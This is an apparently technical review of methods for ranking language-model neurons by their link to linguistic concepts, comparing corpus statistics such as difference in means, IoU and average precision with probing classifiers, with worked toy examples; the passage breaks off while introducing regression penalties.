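# Corpus-based and classifier-based methods for linking neurons to concepts in language models

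## What it means to link a neuron to a concept

Neuron analysis is a branch of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. Researchers choose a named property of language, such as the past tense or plural nouns, and look for neurons in a language model whose values vary with it. The result is usually a list of neurons ranked by how closely they are tied to the property. There are two main ways to produce such a list. Some researchers compute a statistic for each neuron over annotated text. Others train a small classifier to recognise the property from all the neurons together, then check which neurons contribute most to its output. The resulting lists can differ a good deal, and it is hard to tell which is right because nobody has a correct list to compare them with.

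### Neurons and activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer first mixes in information from other tokens (the attention step), then transforms each token's vector separately in a small feed-forward network, or MLP. The result is a new vector of the same length for each token. BERT-base, a 2018 Google model that much of this literature uses, has twelve such layers and vectors of 768 numbers. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) count the initial token embedding as a thirteenth layer and get 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons.

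Researchers use "neuron" in both a broad and a narrow sense. In their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) apply the word to any single dimension of any component's output, so each of the 768 numbers leaving a BERT-base layer is a neuron. The experiments that compare the two families of methods mostly follow this usage. Other researchers use the word only for units inside the MLP. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) define a neuron as one of the MLP's intermediate dimensions. There are typically four times as many of these as there are numbers in the layer's vector.

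*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) explains the reason for the narrower usage. An MLP unit passes through a nonlinearity, a simple function that acts on each number separately, but the layer's output vector does not. In principle, one could rotate the whole space of output vectors and adjust the surrounding weight matrices to match, and the model would behave the same even though every coordinate had changed. The architecture therefore doesn't require any single coordinate of the output to be meaningful, whereas the nonlinearity makes it more likely that a single MLP unit is. Gurnee and colleagues allow that quirks of training may still align concepts with output coordinates.

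A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a token. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, write the activation of neuron $n$ for token $w$ as $z(n,w)$. The same neuron will generally have different activations for "capital" in a sentence about France and in one about banking, because attention mixes information from the surrounding words into the vector. A neuron can also have several activations for one word. BERT's tokenizer breaks "Mauritians" into four pieces, for example, while linguists label whole words, so researchers have to merge the four activations into one. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, take the average, while Dalvi and colleagues used the last piece's activation in their redundancy study.

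### From a concept to labelled text

Here, a concept is a property that someone can mark on words or sentences. Sajjad and colleagues give the example "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA", in which "receives" has three labels that can each serve as a concept: the suffix label "s", the part-of-speech tag for a third-person singular verb, and a chunking tag that marks the start of a verb phrase. Antverg and Belinkov took their labels for morphology (tense, number, gender and the like) from the Universal Dependencies treebanks, a multilingual collection of parsed sentences. Where no annotation exists, researchers can create their own. *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani, 2023) describes NeuroX, an open-source toolkit that labels words using a vocabulary list, a text pattern, or a short function such as "ends in -ing".

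Linking a neuron to a concept requires both words that express the concept and a contrast set, the words they are compared with. The choice of contrast set can change the result. Fan and colleagues use every other word in the corpus. Antverg and Belinkov compare the values of one attribute, such as past and present tense, and leave out words that lack the attribute. For example, a neuron that is active on all verbs regardless of tense looks like a decent past-tense neuron when past-tense verbs are compared with all other words, since most of those words are not verbs. Comparing past-tense verbs only with present-tense verbs shows that the neuron doesn't distinguish between the tenses.

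Gurnee and colleagues describe the same problem with the concept "politician". A neuron for any political content passes the test if the negative examples are names of other people, and a neuron for people in general passes if they are random words. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, used a stricter design to find neurons for Python's "for" loop in a model trained on code. He built a contrast set in which the token "for" appears in comments, strings and names. Subtracting one set's average from the other's removes the token's own contribution.

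### Scores and rankings

Methods in both families use the activations and the labels to assign each neuron $n$ a score $R(n,C)$ for the concept $C$, then sort the neurons by score. The researcher keeps the top $k$. According to Antverg and Belinkov, an ideal method would select, for a given $k$, the set of $k$ neurons whose activations together contain more information about the concept than those of any other set of $k$ neurons.

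In the NeuroX paper, Dalvi and colleagues list the words that most strongly activate some neurons. For neuron 624 in layer 9 of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, the words are "supplied", "deposited", "supervised", "paled" and "summoned", and the neuron is labeled "past-tense verb". Lists like this suggest that at least some neurons correspond to concepts. Other lists match their labels less well. The top five words for a BERT neuron labeled "gerund" include "creates", and those for a RoBERTa neuron with the same label include "bonuses".

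A ranking also includes every neuron, even the hundreds that may have nothing to do with the concept, and has no cutoff to separate the relevant ones from the rest. Wilam names this missing threshold as one of the known faults of neuron lists. In practice, researchers choose the cutoff $k$ by hand. Fan and colleagues compare the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons of a layer, and Antverg and Belinkov use the top 100 of 768 when they look at overlaps.

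### Where the families divide

Sajjad and colleagues sort the field into five classes: visualisation, corpus-based methods, probing-based methods, causation-based methods and a miscellaneous class that includes clustering. They divide corpus-based methods into "concept search", which starts from a neuron and looks for what it responds to, and "neuron search", which starts from a concept and looks for neurons linked to it. Probing-based methods also go from concept to neurons, using a probe, which is a classifier trained on a model's activations. Neuron search and probing are therefore direct alternatives, and both need labelled text.

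Corpus-based and classifier-based methods differ in how they turn activations into a score. A corpus-based method computes a statistic for each neuron separately, such as a difference between two averages, without training anything. Such methods are still in use. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks sentences by the activation of a single MLP unit and scores the unit by how reliably the concept's sentences rank above the others. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) finds neurons specific to one language by comparing how often each neuron fires on text in different languages. A classifier-based method trains one model on all the activations together and ranks the neurons using that model's weights or performance. Wilam observes that interpretability research as a whole has moved towards the second approach, examining a trained model instead of the neurons themselves. In his account, the shift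 was a response to real problems, including neurons with mixed meanings and interpretations that did not carry over from one study to the next. The drawback is that researchers then study the language model indirectly, through a second trained model.

Several related methods start from a neuron instead of a concept chosen beforehand. In visualisation, a person looks for a pattern in one neuron's activations across many sentences, which Sajjad and colleagues call subjective and impossible to extend to a whole network. Description methods use another language model to write a free-text label for each neuron, such as "legal clauses", but the descriptions are often poor. Feldhus and Kopf report that in the best-known study, which covered all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 out of 1 when a second model used them to predict the neurons' activations.

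Attribution methods trace which neurons contributed to a single prediction, but this alone does not show what those neurons respond to in other contexts. *NEAT* (2025) is closer to the subject of this report because it takes a concept and ranks neurons. However, it scores each neuron by how much the likelihood of concept-related words changes when that neuron is switched off. This measures a causal effect, whereas a corpus statistic or a probe measures only association.

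### Why there is no answer key

Fan and colleagues argue that listing the true past-tense neurons is not feasible, and that there is "no single correct answer" for such a list to contain. If there were a list, each method's ranking of neurons could be scored against it.

Linking a neuron to a concept is difficult partly because models spread concepts across neurons. Sajjad and colleagues distinguish focused neurons, which learn a single concept alone, from group neurons, which represent a concept only in combination with others. In the translation models they review, small closed classes such as articles or months of the year were represented by few neurons, while open classes such as nouns took a great many. An annotator listing the neurons for nouns would therefore have no obvious cutoff.

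A single neuron can also respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They can arise when a network has more properties to track than neurons, so it must represent some properties as overlapping combinations of neurons, which is called superposition. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) treat this as the basic difficulty in interpreting large models neuron by neuron. Polysemantic neurons may still be useful evidence, though. Sajjad and colleagues cite a neuron in a translation model that takes positive values on present-tense verbs and negative values on past-tense ones, and *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) presents different concepts as occupying different ranges of one neuron's activation. Whether such a neuron should be listed under one concept or both depends partly on the definition used.

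Redundancy is the strongest reason to doubt that a concept has a unique set of neurons. In a 2020 study, Dalvi and colleagues recorded every neuron's activations over roughly 44,000 tokens of newspaper text, computed the correlation between every pair of neurons, and grouped those that rose and fell together or in exact opposition. They kept one randomly chosen neuron from each group and trained classifiers for eleven language tasks on what remained. With BERT, they could discard 85% of the neurons with no loss of average accuracy. For any one task, at least 92% were dispensable. These figures apply only to the classifiers' inputs. BERT itself ran with all its neurons, so the results do not show that it would work with 85% of them deleted. But if two neurons are near copies, one ranking method may list the first and another the second, so two lists can share few neurons and still be equally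 good.

Even a purely statistical target, the most informative set of $k$ neurons on a given corpus, is infeasible to compute in general. There are about $1.9 \times 10^{22}$ ways to choose 10 neurons from 768, and 768! ways to order all 768, a number with more than 1,800 digits. The problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. *Variable Selection is Hard* (2014) recounts Natarajan's older proof of an analogous result in statistics, that it is NP-hard to find the linear fit with the fewest nonzero coefficients that stays within a given error.

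*Solving the Best Subset Selection Problem via Suboptimal Algorithms* (2025) describes the usual shortcuts, which are to add variables one at a time, choosing the one that helps most at each step, or to start with all of them and remove them one by one. Both are fast but can miss the best set. The neuron-ranking methods use comparable shortcuts. When $k$ was small, Gurnee and colleagues could prove their choice of neurons optimal, but only among neurons they had already shortlisted by the difference in mean activation. "Optimal" there means best for a linear classifier on one dataset, so the proof doesn't show which neurons the language model relies on.

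### What the rankings are for

People still want these lists, partly for practical reasons. One use is editing a model's behaviour. Sajjad and colleagues describe how researchers turned present-tense translations into past-tense ones by changing the values of the tense neuron mentioned above, and others like it, while the model was running. The same technique might reduce gender bias in a model's output. Another use is to reduce computation. By filtering out redundant layers and neurons, Dalvi and colleagues kept 97% of task performance with at most a tenth of the original neurons as features, and ran some tasks up to 6.2 times faster. People are also curious about how a network organises language. According to the survey, neurons for word morphology tend to lie in the lower and middle layers, and neurons for syntax higher up.

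A list of neurons that serves one of these purposes may fail at another. A compact classifier only needs neurons that contain the information, but editing works only if the model also uses those neurons. Antverg and Belinkov call the first kind of information "encoded" and the second "used", and they found that the two overlap but are not identical.

Much of the dispute between corpus-based and classifier-based methods comes from how they score neurons. A statistic computed separately for each neuron leaves out what neurons convey jointly, while a classifier's weight on one neuron depends on which others were available to it, so it is unclear which kind of score deserves more trust. Rankings are usually evaluated by the accuracy of a classifier trained on the top neurons, which may favour rankings that came from a classifier. Other questions are how often the two families of methods pick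 out the same neurons in practice, whether altering those neurons changes the model's output, and whether any of this holds outside BERT and its relatives, in models many times their size.

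## The case for scoring each neuron on the corpus

Researchers use four corpus-based scores, each of which reduces a neuron's activations on labelled text to one number. A neuron scores higher on all four if it behaves differently on the concept, but each score measures that difference in its own way, and they can rank the same neurons differently.

### Difference in means

The simplest score is the gap between two averages. Antverg and Belinkov introduced it under the name Probeless, because it needs no probe. For each value $z$ of an attribute they average the activation vectors of all words with that value, which gives a vector $q(z)$. They then compute

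$$r = \sum_{z,z' \in Z} |q(z) - q(z')|,$$

taking the absolute value separately in each coordinate, so that $r$ has one entry per neuron. Sorting the entries from high to low gives the ranking.

For an attribute with two values, such as past and present tense, the score is the absolute gap between the two averages. (The sum counts each pair twice, but that doubles every neuron's score and doesn't change the ranking.) With three values, such as masculine, feminine and neuter, the three gaps always add up to twice the distance between the highest and lowest averages, so the middle average doesn't affect the score. A neuron whose average differs only for the neuter can therefore tie with one whose averages for the three genders are evenly spaced. The score ranks neurons for gender as a whole and doesn't show which ones go with the feminine.

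Fan and colleagues use the same name for a slightly different score,

$$R(n,C) = \mu(C) - \mu(\hat{C}),$$

where $\mu(C)$ is neuron $n$'s average activation on the concept's words and $\mu(\hat{C})$ its average on all other words. They write the difference with its sign. A neuron whose activation drops sharply on the concept gets a large negative score here and lands at the bottom of the list, whereas Antverg and Belinkov's formula would place it near the top. The translation neuron that is positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones is a case in point: with the sign kept, and each tense set against the other, it can head the list for the present tense while coming last for the past.

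Antverg and Belinkov tested their ranking, Probeless, on three layers of multilingual BERT, using nine languages and 13 morphological attributes. The top-ranked neurons for an attribute were often similar across languages. For grammatical number, Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 neurons, where two random lists would share about 13. Probeless was more consistent across languages than the two classifier-based rankings they compared it with. This suggests that the ranking doesn't just reflect peculiarities of one treebank. But some of the overlap may arise because the score is in raw activation units, so a neuron with unusually large activations can rank highly for many attributes. In XLM-R, a second multilingual model, even lists for different attributes usually overlapped more than expected by chance. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that some neurons encode several attributes, but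 neurons with large activations would produce the same pattern.

### Overlap above a threshold

Intersection over union, or IoU, first turns each neuron into a yes-or-no detector. The researcher picks a threshold $\delta$ and counts the neuron as active on a token $w$ if $z(n,w) > \delta$. The score is the number of tokens on which the neuron is active and the concept is present, divided by the number on which at least one of these holds:

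$$\text{IoU}(n,C) = \frac{\sum_{w} \mathbb{1}(z(n,w) > \delta \,\wedge\, w \in C)}{\sum_{w} \mathbb{1}(z(n,w) > \delta \,\vee\, w \in C)}.$$

The score equals 1 if the neuron is active on exactly the concept's tokens and 0 if it is never active on any of them. It is lowered both by concept tokens on which the neuron is inactive and by other tokens on which it is active.

The IoU score came from computer vision, where researchers used it to match neurons with labelled regions of images. Mu and Andreas (2020) brought it to language in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. For a given neuron, they searched for the concept, or the combination of concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT, that gave the highest IoU. Fan and colleagues instead fixed a concept and ranked every neuron by its score against it.

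In an image classifier, Mu and Andreas set a separate threshold for each neuron so that it was active on 0.5% of inputs. Their language model did natural language inference, which means deciding whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from a first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. Its units passed through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so Mu and Andreas counted any value above zero as active. Many of these units tracked shallow cues. One was active when "man" appeared in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and others responded to verbs such as "sitting" or "sleeping" that often mark a contradiction in the training data. The better a formula matched a unit, the less accurate the language model was on the inputs that activated it (a correlation of −0.60). In the image classifier, the correlation was positive, at 0.31. The method therefore found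 shortcuts that made the language model unreliable.

IoU scores are hard to interpret. In the image model, the average IoU for the best single concept was 0.059, and it rose to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. The threshold partly explains these low scores. If a neuron may be active on only 0.5% of inputs, its IoU for a concept that covers 5% of them cannot exceed 0.1. A high IoU can also be fairly uninformative. A neuron that is always active has an IoU equal to the concept's share of the tokens, which is large for a common concept. One of Mu and Andreas's language units reached 0.586 with a formula that amounts to "the premise contains a noun, and a few particular words are missing from the hypothesis". Most pairs of sentences fit that description, and Mu and Andreas mark the unit as unclear. IoU may still be useful for ranking neurons for one concept on one corpus, but an IoU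 of 0.3 for nouns doesn't mean the same thing as an IoU of 0.3 for plural proper names.

The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) criticises Mu and Andreas for not validating their explanations. This criticism is a little harsh, since they used the explanations to write inputs that changed the model's predictions as expected. But a high IoU alone shows only that a neuron's activations and a concept tend to occur together.

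### Average precision

Average precision avoids the threshold by using all of them. Sort the inputs by the neuron's activation, highest first, and go down the list. At each distinct activation value $k$, the precision $P_k$ is the share of inputs so far that have the concept, and the recall $R_k$ is the share of the concept's inputs found so far. The score weights each precision by the recall gained at that step:

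$$\text{AP} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k.$$

A neuron scores 1 if its output is higher for every example of the concept than for any other input. If its output is the same for all inputs, its score is the fraction of inputs that are examples of the concept.

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, used this score to look for what they call expert units. They treated each neuron in the trained model as a ready-made classifier and checked whether it detected a given concept. To get one number per neuron for each sentence, they took the neuron's highest activation over the sentence's tokens. They covered four linear layers in every transformer block, or 414,720 units in GPT-2 Large. Their 1,641 concepts were word meanings from the WordNet dictionary, with between 100 and 1,000 positive and negative example sentences for each.

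Good single-neuron detectors were common. In RoBERTa-large, nearly every concept of the ordinary kind (defined by contrasting sentences that use a word in one sense with sentences that don't contain the word) had at least one unit with an average precision above 0.90. The median concept had seven units above 0.95, out of 221,184. Each concept's list of units also reflected its meaning. For "chair" as furniture, the concepts with the most similar lists included "table", "bed" and "cup", while for "chair" as a professor's post they included "fellow" and "director".

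Suau and colleagues also report that models with more expert units do better on standard language tasks, with an $r^2$ of 0.833. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose the threshold for counting a unit as an expert to maximise that correlation, and at most five models had the task results needed to compute it. The chosen threshold was stable when they varied the tasks, but that doesn't make up for having so few models.

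More recently, *Psychological Concept Neurons* used average precision to score MLP units in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 60 statements from a personality questionnaire, and picked the 1,000 highest-scoring units for each of five traits. These units were concentrated in layers 6–11 and 16–19.

### Mean Select and a worked example

Fan and colleagues proposed a fourth score, Mean Select, as a demonstration of how to test a new method. Their reasoning was that a neuron for a concept should have consistently high activations across the contexts where the concept appears, but that some neurons are high everywhere. They therefore subtract the average over other words, as in Probeless, and divide by how widely the neuron varies on the concept:

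$$R(n,C) = \frac{\mu(C) - \mu(\hat{C})}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}},$$

where $n_{\max}$ and $n_{\min}$ are the neuron's highest and lowest activations on the concept's words. In their tests its lists were closest to those of Probeless, as one would expect from the shared numerator.

A toy corpus of eight tokens is enough to make the four scores disagree. Four tokens express the concept and four do not, and two neurons have these activations:

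| | On the concept | Off the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 2, 2 |
| Neuron B | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Neuron A averages 2 on text with the concept and 1 on text without it, a difference of 1. Neuron B averages 0.75 and 0, a difference of 0.75, so A ranks higher by difference in means.

With a threshold of 0.5, A is active on all four concept tokens and on two others, so its IoU is 4/6, or 0.67. B is active on three concept tokens and nothing else, so its IoU is 3/4, or 0.75.

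Average precision treats tokens with the same activation as one step. Sorting by A's activations puts two concept tokens first, then two false alarms, then the other two concept tokens. Half of the recall comes at a precision of 1 and half at 4/6, so the score is 0.83. Sorting by B's activations puts three concept tokens first. The fourth is among the tokens tied at zero, where the precision is 4/8, so the score is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875.

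Mean Select divides A's difference of 1 by a range of 2, and B's difference of 0.75 by a range of 1.

| Score | Neuron A | Neuron B | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 1 | 0.75 | A |
| IoU (threshold 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.75 | B |
| Average precision | 0.83 | 0.875 | B |
| Mean Select | 0.5 | 0.75 | B |

The three scores that favour B all reward clean separation. B is on when the concept is present and off when it is absent, with one mistake. A rises by exactly 1 when the concept is present, but it also rises by 2 on half of the tokens for some unrelated reason, which makes the concept harder to detect. The difference in means averages out this unrelated variation. That is an advantage for measuring how much the concept changes the neuron's activation, but a drawback for measuring how well one could detect the concept from that activation.

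The scores also differ for neurons whose activation falls on the concept. Suppose neuron C outputs 0 on the concept and 1 everywhere else, which separates the tokens perfectly. Antverg and Belinkov's formula gives it a 1, the same score as neuron A. The signed version gives it −1, its IoU is 0 at any threshold of 0 or above, and its average precision is 0.5, no better than that of a neuron whose output is constant. A researcher who wants to find such neurons has to use the absolute difference or compute the other scores again on the negated activations.

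### Why not train anything?

The main argument for these methods is that they can't learn the task. A classifier trained on 768 activations may find some combination that predicts the labels even if the language model never organised its activations around the concept, which makes it hard to tell how much of the result is due to the classifier. A difference in means has no adjustable weights, so if a neuron's average activation is higher on past-tense verbs than on present-tense ones, the difference comes from the language model's response to this text.

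Scoring neurons on the corpus also takes little computation. Probeless needs one pass over the data, keeping a running total per neuron and class. Fan and colleagues' part-of-speech data has about 40,000 words, so scoring one 768-neuron layer for one concept means adding some 31 million numbers. Once the activations are available, a laptop can do this in well under a second. Average precision also requires sorting, but running the language model is still the slow part. Suau and colleagues estimated that running BERT-base over the roughly 2.5 million sentences in their dataset would take about six hours on one graphics processor, or 45 minutes on eight. Antverg and Belinkov contrast the speed of averaging and sorting with the slow step-by-step search that the Gaussian classifier requires.

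The scores are also repeatable, because the model, the text and the labels fully determine them. Fan and colleagues ranked neurons with a classifier, which required choosing the strength of the penalties on its weights and drawing a random sample of negative examples, and either step can change the order. A neuron's corpus score doesn't depend on which other neurons the researcher includes, so one can compare a neuron in layer 3 with one in layer 9 without retraining anything. Because each score is for a specific neuron in the language model, other researchers can look that neuron up, record it on new text or switch it off.

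Scoring neurons on the corpus does involve some fitting, because keeping the best of hundreds of thousands is a form of selection. With little text, the top neurons may score well by chance. *Psychological Concept Neurons* is exposed to this problem because it selects from roughly 459,000 MLP units using a dozen statements per trait. By a rough normal approximation, if the units responded randomly and independently, the best one would still rank a statement of the right trait above one of another trait about nine times in ten. With 100 positive and 100 negative sentences, the smallest sets that Suau and colleagues allowed, the best unit would do so only about two times in three, so chance cannot explain average precisions above 0.95.

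The questionnaire study's finding that the five traits' neurons barely overlap has a related problem. The same 60 statements serve as positives for one trait and as negatives for the other four, so a neuron's scoring well on one trait lowers its score on the rest. This design would produce some separation even if the neurons had nothing to do with personality.

### Thresholds, units and contrast sets

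A standing complaint is that the thresholds are arbitrary. In the toy example, raising the activation threshold for IoU from 0.5 to 1.5 reverses the order of the two neurons, because B is then never active and scores 0, while A scores 2/6. For a unit that follows a ReLU, zero is a natural threshold because the unit is off below it, and average precision needs no threshold. Neither choice settles where to cut off the ranked list, but a list ranked by a classifier's weights usually needs a cutoff too.

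A more serious objection is that a neuron's scale can be arbitrary. Halving a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and doubling its outgoing weights halves its activations without changing what the network computes. Doing this to neuron A lowers its difference in means to 0.5, below B's 0.75. The ranking changes even though the model's behaviour doesn't, so it is hard to defend as a ranking of what the neurons do.

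The scale of a neuron's activations doesn't affect average precision, which uses only their order, or Mean Select, where the scale cancels. But Mean Select divides by the range, which depends on just two tokens. If one of B's activations on the concept increases from 1 to 10, B's difference in means rises to 3 while its Mean Select score falls to 0.3. Adding text to the corpus can also widen the range but never narrow it, so scores from corpora of different sizes aren't comparable. Dividing by the standard deviation would be more stable.

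The choice of contrast set affects all of these scores. Suau and colleagues also tested 297 concepts for which both sets of sentences contain the same word, with a different meaning in each set. The units did far worse on these than on the ordinary concepts. In RoBERTa-large, about 15% of the ordinary concepts had a unit with an average precision of at least 0.997, while only 5% of the same-word concepts had one that reached even 0.985. Many of the units that scored well as detectors of a word's meaning may therefore have been detecting the word itself, at least in part. A classifier trained on the same sentences could make the same mistake, so the problem calls for a carefully designed contrast set but doesn't favor classifiers.

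### The calibrated concept profile

Wilam gives the fullest reply to these objections. He accepts that earlier neuron lists had real faults, but attributes them to how researchers chose the text and reported the numbers. His calibrated concept profile is still a difference in means for each neuron, but it adds a controlled set of inputs, a unit of measurement for each neuron and an estimate of noise. He computed these profiles for Python constructs using OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model with 147,456 MLP units.

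Wilam generates his prompts with a program. He measured how often each kind of name, nesting and neighbouring statement occurs in 253,398 public Python files, and the program samples from those rates and logs every choice. It produces two sets of prompts for each construct and a third set that all constructs share. When the construct is the "for" loop, set A contains loops in varied surroundings. Set B, the contrast set, contains the comments, strings and names already mentioned, and sometimes the word "for" in a comprehension, Python's one-line notation for building a list. Set C is ordinary code generated without targeting any construct, and it shows how each neuron normally behaves.

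The unit comes from set C. Wilam sorts positions in a prompt into 20 kinds, by the class of token (a keyword or an identifier, for example) and by which fifth of the prompt it falls in. For each neuron and each kind of position he records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on set C. With $a_n(x)$ for the activation of neuron $n$ at the construct's first token in prompt $x$, the profile is

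$$p_n = \underset{x \in A}{\text{mean}}\left[\frac{a_n(x) - \mu}{\sigma}\right] - \underset{x \in B}{\text{mean}}\left[\frac{a_n(x) - \mu}{\sigma}\right],$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are those of neuron $n$ at the relevant kind of position. An entry of 2 means that the neuron responds to the loop by two of its ordinary standard deviations more than it responds to the bare word. This takes care of the scale problem, since halving a neuron's activations also halves $\sigma$.

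Wilam measures the noise by building the whole collection of prompts twice. Each set has 720 prompts, made from eight basic forms of the construct in 90 surroundings each. The second set keeps the forms but changes the surroundings. He takes the cosine between the two profiles and converts it to a distance, $\sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$. He calls this distance the twin unit and expresses other differences as multiples of it, which shows whether two profiles differ by more than a redraw of the prompts would produce.

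Before interpreting a profile, Wilam runs two null checks. In one, he shuffles the labels of sets A and B and recomputes the profile. In the other, he splits a single set in half and treats the halves as A and B. Neither check should produce a real profile, and he requires the true profile to be larger than 95% of the null profiles the checks produce. Seven further checks, which have no pass threshold, measure how much the profile depends on factors such as prompt length. He reports their results as limits on how the profile can be used.

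The readings on OpenCoder-1.5B were very stable. The two draws gave profiles with a median cosine of 0.986 over 188 constructs. Wilam ran the null checks on 31 constructs, and all of them passed. The true profile was typically 10.7 times the 95% level for shuffled labels and 12.8 times the level for split halves. Using 56 of the 720 prompts was usually enough to reproduce the full profile to a cosine of 0.99.

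A copy of the model with random weights also gave similar profiles on the two draws, with a cosine of about 0.71, because the prompts have a repeatable structure that any network will pass on. Stability is therefore evidence only to the extent that the trained model's cosine exceeds this baseline.

For each construct, Wilam also lists its "carriers", the 5% of neurons with the largest entries. Two random lists of this size would share 5% of their members, while the lists from the two draws for "for" share 87%, which is about the highest overlap to expect. "For" as a loop and "for" in a comprehension share only about 25%. The loop "for" shares 49% of its carriers between indented and unindented positions, where the tokenizer gives the word two different tokens. So neither the word nor its grammatical role alone determines which neurons are carriers. Without the 5% and 87% figures for comparison,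 readers couldn't tell whether 49% was high or low.

A neuron that carries "for" can also carry other constructs. Neurons that carry many other constructs are the most likely to carry the loop as well, at up to five times the average rate. Wilam's lists identify neurons that respond strongly to "for", which doesn't mean that those neurons are dedicated to it.

Wilam also trained linear probes to tell set A from set B. Their median accuracy was at least 0.998 on every trained checkpoint, which is too close to the maximum to rank constructs or follow changes during training, whereas the profiles kept changing. This is a fair point against probe accuracy as a measure, but it doesn't show that his lists are better than a classifier-based method's, because he didn't rank neurons by the probes' weights.

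The remaining checks gave mixed results. When Wilam reweighted the prompts to a different mixture of surroundings, the profile moved by a median of 2.34 twin units and stayed within one unit for only four of the 188 constructs. The profile therefore describes a neuron's response to one population of programs. Wilam treats this as the reason to declare the population, which seems right, but it means researchers with different reference corpora should expect different lists. The twin unit also understates the error, because both draws share the same eight basic forms and so it omits any variation that other forms would introduce. Wilam found this problem himself and computes his margins of error by resampling the forms instead, though the margins are still too narrow for 33 constructs.

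His contrast set did not entirely work either, because sets A and B contained neighbouring constructs at different rates. The rates should differ by at most 0.15, but for the eight compound statements, which include "for", the largest difference per statement had a median of 0.37. Correcting for this moved the profile of "for" by 2.95 twin units, though the list of its carriers stayed about the same. For "with", another compound statement, the list changed as well. The null checks can't catch this kind of fault, because shuffling the labels removes both the intended and the unwanted differences between the sets.

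The choice of unit also affects which neurons are listed. When Wilam used fewer kinds of position to compute $\sigma$, the new lists typically shared between 73% and 87% of their neurons with the old ones. This was a larger change than a second draw would cause for 78 to 167 of the 169 constructs compared, depending on how coarse the kinds were. There may be no single best unit. Deleting the carriers harmed the model's predictions more than deleting random neurons did, but deleting carriers chosen with one coarse $\sigma$ per neuron harmed them even more. At the end of training, the extra loss was 0.73 nats (a unit of prediction error) with the coarse $\sigma$ and 0.40 with the finer one. Wilam's explanation is that the finer unit leaves out neurons that are large only because of their position, and that deleting larger neurons does more harm.

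All of this evidence comes from one author's preprint, which covers one model and one programming language, and Wilam says a replication on a second model has yet to be done. He argues that the method would carry over to ordinary language given a tagger and a definition of when each word is "out of its role". That definition could be hard to supply for the morphological concepts in most of this literature. For example, "ate" is always past tense, so outside of quotation it never appears without the concept.

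### Groups of neurons

Calibration does not answer Sajjad and colleagues' objection that this whole family of methods cannot find neurons that represent a concept only in combination. Wilam's carriers are the neurons with the largest individual responses. The toy example illustrates the problem if we add a neuron D with values 0, 0, 2, 2 on the concept tokens and the same values on the other tokens. Its difference in means is zero, so a corpus method would discard it. But A minus D is exactly 1 on every concept token and 0 on every other token, so the pair detects the concept perfectly, better than A or B alone.

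Defenders of single-neuron scores can answer that D carries no information about the concept by itself, and that a list of concept neurons is easier to interpret without it. This answer is reasonable if the goal is to learn what individual neurons respond to, but less satisfying if the goal is to find where the model stores a concept. Suau and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their hardest cases, where telling apart two meanings of the same word may take a set of units, a possibility they had not explored.

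## The case for training a classifier

Neurons A and D from the toy example together detect the concept perfectly, but a corpus score discards D because each neuron is scored separately. A classifier receives all the activations at once, so it can use the pair. Researchers rank neurons with two kinds of classifier. A linear classifier gives each neuron a weight, and the neurons with the largest weights rank highest. A Gaussian classifier models how the activations vary within each class, and researchers build the ranking by repeatedly adding the neuron that most improves its predictions.

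### Logistic regression

The usual linear classifier is logistic regression. It multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability that the word $w$ expresses the concept:

$$P_\theta(C \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(w)}}, \qquad s(w) = b + \sum_n \theta_n\, z(n,w).$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the weight of neuron $n$ and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce a loss, the sum of $-\log P$ over all words, where $P$ is the probability the classifier gives to the word's correct label. A word adds almost nothing to the loss when $P$ is near 1, but a large amount when the classifier is confident in the wrong label and $P$ is near 0.

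In the toy example, a weight of 4 on A, a weight of −4 on D and a constant of −2 give $s = 2$ on every concept token and $s = -2$ on every other token. The probabilities are then 0.88 and 0.12, so the classifier gets every token right. D's negative weight cancels the part of A's activation that is unrelated to the concept. The method ranks neurons by the absolute value of their weights, so A and D tie for first.

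If there are several labels, such as the parts of speech, the classifier has a separate weight for each pair of neuron and label. It computes one sum per label and converts the sums into probabilities that add up to 1.

### What the penalties do

Plain logistic regression ranks neurons poorly. In the toy example, doubling the weights moves the probabilities to 0.98 and 0.02, which lowers the loss. Doubling them again lowers it further, so training never converges. Near-copies cause another problem. If two neurons always have the same activation, weights of 2 and 2 produce the same predictions as 5 and −1, so the data doesn't favour either pair.

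Researchers therefore add a penalty on the weights. Fan and colleagues compare three versions. Writing $\mathcal{L}_0(\theta)$ for the loss without a penalty, they are

$$\text{Lasso:}\quad \mathcal{L}_0(\theta) + \lambda_1 \sum_n |\theta_n|$$

$$\text{Ridge:}\quad \mathcal{L}_0(\theta) + \lambda_2 \sum_n \theta_n^2$$

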